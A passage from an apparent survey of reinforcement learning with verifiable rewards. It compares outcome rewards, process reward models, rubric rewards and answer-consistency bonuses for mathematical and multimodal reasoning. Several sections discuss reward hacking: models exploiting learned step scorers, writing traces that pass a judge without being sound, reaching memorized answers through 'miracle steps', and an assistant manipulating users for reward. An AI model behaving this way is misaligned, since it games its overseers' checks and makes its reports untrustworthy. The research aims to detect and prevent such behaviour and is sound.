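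Wen and colleagues looked for such progress by repeating the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether the reasoning traces were sound. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, which suggests that training did more than increase the number of right answers. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question among these, only about 70% of the right answers had sound traces. In the final version of the paper, Wen and colleagues (2026) concede that an outcome reward alone may not be able to remove the remaining flaws.

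The judge rejected about 30% of the traces behind right answers. Probably either many of those traces contained gaps or slips that didn't affect the answer, or the judge rejected some sound ones. Blind guessing can't explain the figure, because these problems had whole-number answers, which are hard to guess.

### The dispute over Pass@K

The theorem was part of a reply to the more basic challenge that RLVR may not improve reasoning at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K responses has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, an original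 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at K = 128 than its trained counterpart.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. In their view, RLVR makes good responses more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a milder version of the same pattern.

To check whether base models reached some of these answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes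 on these problems, though the AIME sample is tiny.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. The chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would usually all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds about one time in five. On this account, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability.

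Others blame the metric, because Pass@K at K = 1,024 gives a model the same credit for one right answer as for 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that this emphasizes lucky hits over reliability. It proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the responses are right. Cover@τ measures consistency, but it still doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

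Wen and colleagues changed the metric to include the reasoning. If N of a model's G responses to a question have the right answer, the estimate of Pass@K is

1 − (G − N choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K uses the same formula, but N is the number of responses with both a right answer and a sound trace. In the cafeteria example, two of the four responses gave the right answer, but one of those two contained errors that cancelled out. For K = 2, Pass@K is 5/6 and CoT-Pass@K is 1/2.

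The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B checked each trace three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to pass. They also read some of the difficult cases themselves. In one, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced its centre, but still got the right answer, 480.

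The base model again caught up with the trained one under ordinary Pass@K, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorized because they came out after its training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because many of that set's problems involve physics and free-form answers, while training used only mathematics with whole-number answers.

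### Whether the judge could see the flaws

These results depend on the judge's accuracy. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested that judge and two larger models on 720 solutions with right answers. The problems came from mathematics competitions and school exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program damaged each solution in four ways, and each judge then checked the result three times and accepted or rejected it by majority.

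| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number in the middle changed | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Answer changed throughout the solution | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less so when the same wrong value appeared throughout the solution. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning contained the same wrong value.

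The edits were small, though. A typical solution to the competition problems ran to 12,000 tokens or more, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. The judges can sometimes reject bad reasoning. Qwen3.6, for example, rejected 38% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models. A judge might miss one altered digit but still detect that a solution treats a rhombus as a square.

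The audit therefore makes the AIME result less certain but doesn't overturn it. The comparison is fair only if the judge misses flaws about equally often in both models' traces. Wen and colleagues themselves mention that RLVR may instead have taught the model to write traces in which this judge finds no errors.

The metric also adds little for newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models released in 2026. The newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder to spot, and these results can't show which because the judge misses altered steps.

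An independent test has a similar weakness. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO and had GPT-4o label the errors in its traces. Error-free traces became more common on problems the model could solve both before and after training. But GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time, and Samineni and colleagues caution that a trace without visible errors may still be invalid.

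Some of Wen and colleagues' evidence does not rely on a judge. In programming, a solution has to pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing, so ordinary Pass@K is more trustworthy. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and the trained model still scored higher on most of them as K grew to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in programming with other models. Lucky guesses can't explain the disagreement, so the effect of RLVR probably depends on the starting model and the training recipe.

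Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from successive stages of the DAPO training. Copies trained on traces from later stages performed better, and a copy trained on traces from the finished model came close to that model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME. Even traces that the judge had marked as flawed became more useful for fine-tuning as the DAPO training went on. This is good evidence that an outcome reward makes the traces better training data. It doesn't show that the traces are sound or that the model relies on them, since a model trained with outcome rewards can also end up not using its written reasoning.

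Higher accuracy after RLVR doesn't prove that the theorem's mechanism is at work either. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improve at mathematics even when the reward is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the right answer. If the reward is unrelated to the answer, sound and flawed traces receive the same reward on average, so the theorem predicts that training will favour neither. At least part of the improvement in those models must have another cause.

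## The case for rewarding each step of the reasoning

An outcome reward reinforces some flawed traces along with the sound ones. The most direct remedy is to score each step of a trace, usually with a grader trained for this, called a process reward model.

One argument for step scores is that they locate the error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking the whole solution wrong adds little information. A step label shows how much of the solution was right before the first mistake. In the cafeteria response that correctly computes 23 + 6 = 29 and then subtracts wrongly, a process reward can reinforce the first step and discourage only the second.

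Scoring each step also provides more feedback per response. A trace with 20 steps gets 20 scores instead of one. Even if every response in a group fails, the step scores can still provide a training signal, because some responses go wrong later than others.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that step scoring directly trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward may reinforce a process nobody would approve. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by manipulating them into preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no extra reward for changing what users will want later.

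### Building a step scorer

Building a process reward model takes four steps:

1. **Split the trace.** Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Other developers split at blank lines or at the ends of sentences.
2. **Label the steps.** People mark each step as correct or incorrect, sometimes with a neutral label for steps that are valid but make no progress. They usually stop at the first error, since later steps may build on it.
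3. **Train the scorer.** A language model reads the problem and the solution, and after each step it predicts the label. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and r is the predicted probability that the step is correct, training maximizes the sum of y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) over all the steps.
4. **Combine the scores.** To compare whole solutions, the developer multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest one.

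The table applies this to three of the cafeteria responses, with invented scores.

| Steps | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 8 | 8 | 0.95, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both methods put the sound response far ahead of the one whose errors cancel out, although an answer check would rate those two equally.

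The product and minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently when the solutions differ in length. Six steps that score 0.9 each have a product of 0.53 and a minimum of 0.9. Two steps that score 0.98 and 0.70 have a product of 0.69 and a minimum of 0.70, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product but lower by minimum. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where the scorer picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

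A developer can use such a scorer to select the best of many finished responses, which leaves the model unchanged, or to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Most of the early evidence is about selection.

### The first comparisons with outcome supervision

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the trace error, which is the share of right answers whose traces contain at least one incorrect step. In one such trace, for a problem about a man who uses six face masks a day, a model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered that he uses 12 in two days.

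To train their step scorer, they asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The table shows the main results, where "outcome reward model" means a learned grader that predicts whether a solution's final answer is right.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 responses | Wrong answers | Trace error |
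|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
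| Imitation, then reinforcement with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Imitating human solutions is a form of process supervision, because the model learns from every step. Models trained this way gave about as many wrong answers as models trained by reinforcing right answers, but produced far fewer flawed reasoning traces. This is good evidence that models with similar final accuracy can differ in how well they reason.

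The outcome reward model, however, complicates the case for step labels. It learned only from final answers, yet training and selecting with it cut the trace error to 5.5% without human step labels or a full set of human solutions. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer, and warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. The trace errors are also imprecise. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little.

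Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A base version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

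They then had each grader pick one solution per problem from as many as 1,860. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The step scorer beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

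These two graders had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small graders on identical solutions, with the large step scorer supplying the labels. Step labels worked better than labels based on an answer check, and better than the large scorer's single verdict on the whole solution. Because the same scorer supplied both the step labels and the verdicts, the second comparison isolates the benefit of knowing where the error is. It also suggests that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that the advantage appears as step labels accumulate, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in accuracy.

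OpenAI described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The experiments support this only for choosing among solutions to math problems. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged success by final answers, so the 78.2% may include solutions with unsound reasoning. Their scorer also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag and Bob returns one at random. The scorer accepted a solution that counted five ways to restore the original contents, when there are ten.

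### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without them. Their method takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. If N continuations from a step end in answers a₁ to a_N, and a* is the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

- The soft label is the share of continuations for which a_j = a*.
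- The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a*, and 0 otherwise.

Labeling a step by whether continuations from it reach the correct answer measures how useful the step is, which can differ from whether it is valid. Suppose a solution says that 23 − 20 = 4, and one of eight continuations corrects the error and reaches the right answer, 9. The soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is 1, so under hard labels the false step counts as correct. On difficult problems, a valid step can count as wrong. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time from such a step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

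In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. In the first, the scorer chose one of eight solutions and earned credit if that solution's final answer was correct. In the second, ProcessBench, the scorer must identify the first wrong step or determine that there is none, and its score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

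| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer chosen | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorers rank in opposite orders on the two tests. A scorer trained on continuations predicts success, which helps in choosing an answer, although none of the three scorers beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%. A scorer trained on human labels is much better at finding mistakes. The difference is clearest for solutions with right answers but wrong steps, which process rewards are supposed to catch. The original Math-Shepherd scorer located the error in only 13.9% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the scorer trained on PRM800K.

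The meaning of the labels also affects how to combine the scores. A continuation-based score already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying several of them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues got better results with these scores by using only the last step's score. But the last step contains the answer, so the process reward model then works much like an outcome reward model.

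To fix this, they kept a labelled solution only if the continuations and a model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter scorer built this way reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and located 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in the labels to mistakes by the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still starts from the hard and soft labels but treats them as unreliable.

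Continuation labels also weaken the safety argument for process rewards. Because each label depends on whether the final answer is right, a step can score well without any person endorsing it.

### Checking steps against evidence

Outside mathematics, a step may be a factual claim that a grader can check against a source. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, built a reward from such checks after finding that reasoning models often do worse on tests of factual accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8% on HaluEval-QA, where a model must tell true answers from invented ones, while DeepSeek-V3, which has not had the same large-scale reasoning training, scored 70.6%.

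The method splits the trace into sentences and has a separate model compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence earns +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The total reward is 1 for a right answer plus the average sentence score. For example, a response with a right answer and four sentences, two supported, one neutral and one contradicted, earns 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25.

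GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual, but Li and Ng change the sign for some sentences. A contradicted sentence in a response with a positive advantage gets the corresponding negative advantage, and a supported sentence in a response with a negative advantage gets a positive one. Training can thus discourage a false claim even when the final answer was right, and reinforce a true claim even when the answer was wrong.

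A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. Much of the gain in mathematics probably came from ordinary answer rewards, which the training also included. Comparing the full method with GRPO on the same data is more informative. The full method scored higher on both HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test than GRPO did with answer rewards alone or with the combined reward without the sign changes.

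A sentence can be supported by a source and still be irrelevant to the conclusion, so a model could collect reward by copying facts from the passages. Li and Ng found that responses from their method were about as long as those from plain GRPO, which is evidence against heavy padding. *PRO-Step* (2026) addresses relevance more directly, with a scorer for search-based tasks that checks whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it.

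Other fields need their own definition of a good step. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, accept a sensible step even if it leads nowhere but reject one that would take extensive effort to verify, so they reward reasoning a reader can check. *BioPRM* (2026) labels the steps of biology laboratory protocols and makes separate predictions for the type of error and the soundness of the whole protocol.

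### Process and outcome rewards in the same training run

Fewer studies directly compare step scores with outcome scores in reinforcement learning than in selecting among sampled answers. In an early comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using either Math-Shepherd's score after each step or a single score from an outcome reward model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step scores and to 81.8% with the single score. MATH accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step scores and to 31.3% with the single score. Both scorers were learned models, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores beat checking the final answer directly. It also measured only final-answer accuracy.

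Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared step scores with an answer check in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched an intermediate calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also rated the traces on 45 questions.

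| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

The process reward raised accuracy by ten points over the outcome reward but produced fewer valid traces, about 10 of the 45 compared with 18. The paper's figures contradict its abstract, which claims the reverse for step validity and length. The process reward's traces tended to duplicate steps and contradict themselves. The reward plausibly caused this, because a trace can contain many of the expected calculations without connecting them into an argument.

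The accuracy gain also reflects more than the scoring of steps, because the process reward drew on full reference solutions, which contain more information than an answer key. The process reward gave no credit for valid calculations that the reference didn't use. Each figure comes from one training run of a very small model. The mixture with 10% outcome reward had the most valid traces, but one with 90% got only 49.3% of answers right, less than either reward alone, so combining the two rewards doesn't reliably help.

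### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

If a trace can earn points for its steps and still fail as an argument, a grader may need to judge the trace as a whole. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with an outcome reward and compared its standard Pass@N with a verified Pass@N, which, like CoT-Pass@K, also requires sound reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. On AIME 2024, standard Pass@N kept rising with more attempts, while verified Pass@N levelled off at around 64.

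Four annotators sorted the flawed reasoning behind the model's right answers into six types:

| Type of failure | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
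| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

To investigate where the answers in solutions with miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for those with other types of failure. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some access to the answers without writing out a derivation. It may have memorized them in pretraining, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

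The rubric reward works in three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of criteria for each problem, such as checking a domain condition or proving a pattern in general, without requiring a particular method. It then scores sample responses against these criteria. Finally, a 4-billion-parameter grader learns to reproduce those scores, which range from 0 to 10. The reward depends on the reasoning, so it is still a process reward, but it gives one score for the whole trace.

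The grader detected flawed reasoning behind right answers better than an existing step scorer did, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38 (F1 accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms). However, 17.6% of the responses it gave the top score were still flawed.

Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model with either the rubric reward or an answer check. On AIME 2024, the rubric reward raised verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6%. It also improved standard Pass@N on all four benchmarks, so better reasoning did not mean fewer right answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips.

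This is the best evidence here that rewarding reasoning during training improves it. Its main weakness is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged the final results. Human checkers found that Gemini's verdicts were mostly accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But the model may also have picked up some of Gemini's knowledge of how to solve the problems from the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate that effect from the benefit of the rubric format.

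### Cost, step boundaries and exploitation

The oldest objection to process rewards is that labels are expensive. OpenAI collected more than a million for PRM800K before filtering, all for mathematics. Automation has largely answered this objection. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) generated 1.5 million labels with a binary search for the first error. If continuations from the middle of a solution still reach the correct answer, the error probably comes later, and the search can skip the first half. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a fifth of PRM800K with many solutions labelled only by their outcome. With rubrics, Mang and colleagues call the strong model once per problem, whereas scoring every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls. Labels that measure whether a step is valid,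 and not just useful, remain expensive.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a step. If a scorer gives every valid step 0.97 and the scores are multiplied, the same flawless solution gets 0.74 when split into 10 steps and 0.30 when split into 40. A training reward that adds up step scores has the opposite bias and encourages extra steps. Long traces from reasoning models also contain false starts that the model later corrects, and labels that stop at the first error give no credit for the correction. Two papers partly address this. *VersaPRM*'s instructions count the correction of an earlier mistake as a good step, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tracks whether an error has broken the reasoning and whether a later step has repaired it. Scoring the whole trace with a rubric avoids the need to divide it into steps.

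The most serious objection is that the model may learn to exploit the scorer, which was DeepSeek's reason for avoiding learned graders. When a scorer selects among finished solutions, the model that writes them stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model in whatever direction raises the score, and Pan and colleagues explain that the model's responses move further and further from those the scorer learned from. A scorer's good performance in selection is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to use in training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in the scorer without reasoning any better, and proposes using the answer checker to control when step scores apply. This limits what a model can gain by exploiting the scorer on wrong answers, but offers less protection when the answer is right and the reasoning is bad.

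*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers bring back the vulnerability and opacity that RLVR had removed for final answers. It proposes building solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each step without labels or a learned grader. This check is much harder to fool, but it covers only what the types express, so an operation with the right kind of input can still be the wrong operation. Formal proof checkers go further and verify the logic of each step, but only for problems that can be stated in a formal language.

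## The case for rewarding the answer and its support together

Scoring every step takes a lot of resources and requires a rule for where each step ends. Several methods now add a narrower check to the usual reward for a right answer, testing only whether the final answer follows from the trace.

The best argument for rewarding both is that a trace can support a wrong answer or fail to lead to a right one, and each check catches the failure that the other misses. Passing both checks is also indirect evidence that the steps are sound, because an answer that follows from a false step is usually wrong. This evidence is weaker when the answer is easy to guess.

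### Answers that contradict the trace

An outcome reward doesn't require the answer to match the trace. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch first-person videos of everyday tasks and choose the person's next action. After GRPO with an outcome reward, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one response, the model suggested moving a golf ball to the tee in its trace, but then chose hitting the ball with the club as its answer.

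That figure describes a model after training, so it can't show that the training caused the mismatch. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared models before and after training. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and measured consistency in two ways. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer agreed with the reasoning trace. They also kept the trace, shuffled the multiple-choice options, and checked whether the model chose the same answer again. The benchmarks included MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, and MMVU, which has specialist questions about videos.

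| Training | Trace and answer agree, MathVista | Trace and answer agree, MMVU | Same choice after shuffling, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then Huang and colleagues' method | 87.5% | 82.8% | 74.6% |

GRPO lowered agreement by about three or four points. Human experts who read 50 responses from each benchmark also found a drop, but of only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU. GRPO improved consistency on the shuffling test. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on that test to traces that end with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)", which points to a different option after the shuffle. The damage from outcome rewards in this experiment is therefore modest and depends on the measure.

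Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *SAIL-RL* that training is responsible. When they rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for its answers, agreement between its traces and answers declined late in training.

In most of these mismatches, the reasoning is correct but the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, on MMVU. It wrote correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and flawed reasoning followed by a right answer in only 2.5%. The typical mismatch is like response C in the insurance example, and an outcome reward discourages its sound reasoning along with its wrong decision.

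A third measurement, from *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses rewards instead of comparing the text of the trace with the answer. The researchers had a 3-billion-parameter model write four traces per question and four answers per trace, and scored each trace by the average reward of its four answers. They calculated one advantage for each trace and another for each answer, and counted a trace and its answer as inconsistent if one advantage was positive and the other negative. The inconsistency rate was 25.65% for predicting movement paths and 24.83% for locating objects in images.

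Suppose a model gives four answers from each of four traces. Three answers from the first trace are right, but only one from each of the other traces is. The first trace has a positive advantage, but its wrong answer has a negative advantage. The other traces have negative advantages, but each has one right answer with a positive advantage. So four of the 16 trace-answer pairs (25%) are inconsistent, even if no answer contradicts its trace. The measure captures how much the reward varies across answers from the same trace, not how often answers contradict their traces. This variation matters for training because it makes a single answer a noisy test of a trace.

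### A bonus for traces that make the answer likely

Chen and colleagues' method, GRPO-CARE, adds a bonus to the outcome reward. It needs no step labels and no separate judge during training:

1. The model writes a group of responses, and a program checks the answers. Only responses with right answers can earn the bonus.
2. A reference model reads the question, the video and the trace. It gives a probability for each token of the answer, and the average of these is the trace's likelihood score, p. Scores above 0.95 count as 0.95, so training doesn't push them ever higher.
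3. The threshold is the average score of the right responses minus 0.01.
4. A response that reaches the threshold earns a bonus of 0.5.

If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = r + format reward + 0.5 · r · [1 if p reaches the threshold, otherwise 0]

The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its parameters move 0.5% of the way towards that model's current parameters, so it improves along with the model but changes slowly.

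Insurance response E misreads the deadline as 14 days and notes that day 20 is too late, but still decides in favor of payment. In a group with responses A, B and C, A, B and E have the right answer. If their likelihood scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the threshold is about 0.66. Leaving the format reward aside, A and B get 1.5 with the bonus, E gets 1 and C gets 0. The advantages are +0.82 for A and B, 0 for E and −1.63 for C. With an outcome reward alone, the advantages of A, B and E would each be +0.58. The bonus stops training from reinforcing E, which contradicts itself, but it doesn't separate A from B, because B's claim that the insurer can ignore the deadline also leads to payment.

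The bonus has other weaknesses. Because the threshold depends on the group's average, at least one right response always reaches it, even if none of the traces supports its answer. A trace could also raise its score by stating the answer in the last line, whatever came before. The reference model also receives the video, so it may assign the right answer a high probability without help from the trace. Comparing responses to the same question reduces this last problem, since they share the same video.

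Chen and colleagues tested accuracy on three sets of questions, and GPT-4.1 again judged consistency. They also tried several variants. One removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, as GRPO-CARE does. Another made the bonus proportional to the likelihood. In a third, the reference model wrote its own answer from the trace, and the bonus was given if that answer was right.

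| Method | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New tasks and places | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Proportional bonus | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus for a regenerated answer | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over GRPO, but removing the drift penalty accounts for about half of that gain and for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained on the hardest questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty restricts traces more than answers because traces are longer. The bonus also seems useful, adding 12.4 points of consistency and about two points of accuracy. But more consistency doesn't always mean more accuracy, since the regenerated answers gave the highest consistency yet, on all three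 sets, lower accuracy than having no bonus.

Wang and colleagues tested GRPO-CARE on predicting movement paths, and it performed almost the same as GRPO. The average error fell slightly, from 140.8 to 139.8, while the error at the end of the path rose from 142.7 to 144.9. The researchers were promoting a competing method, and predicting coordinates is unlike choosing among options, but the result gives reason to doubt that the benefit extends to every task.

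GRPO-MA scores each trace by the average reward of several answers written from it. With M answers, the variance of that average is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance for a single answer. Writing more traces with one answer each doesn't reduce the noise in any individual trace's score. On movement paths, GRPO-MA with four traces and four answers each had an average error of 111.6, compared with 123.0 for GRPO with 16 traces and one answer each, and took roughly half as long per training step. GRPO-MA gives higher scores to traces that reliably lead to the right answer, whether or not their steps are true.

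### Asking again with the options shuffled

Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward, which they call Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, then answers again from the same trace with the options in a different order. The table assumes an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct first answer and leaves out the format reward.

| First answer | Second answer | Extra reward | Total |
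|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong choice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
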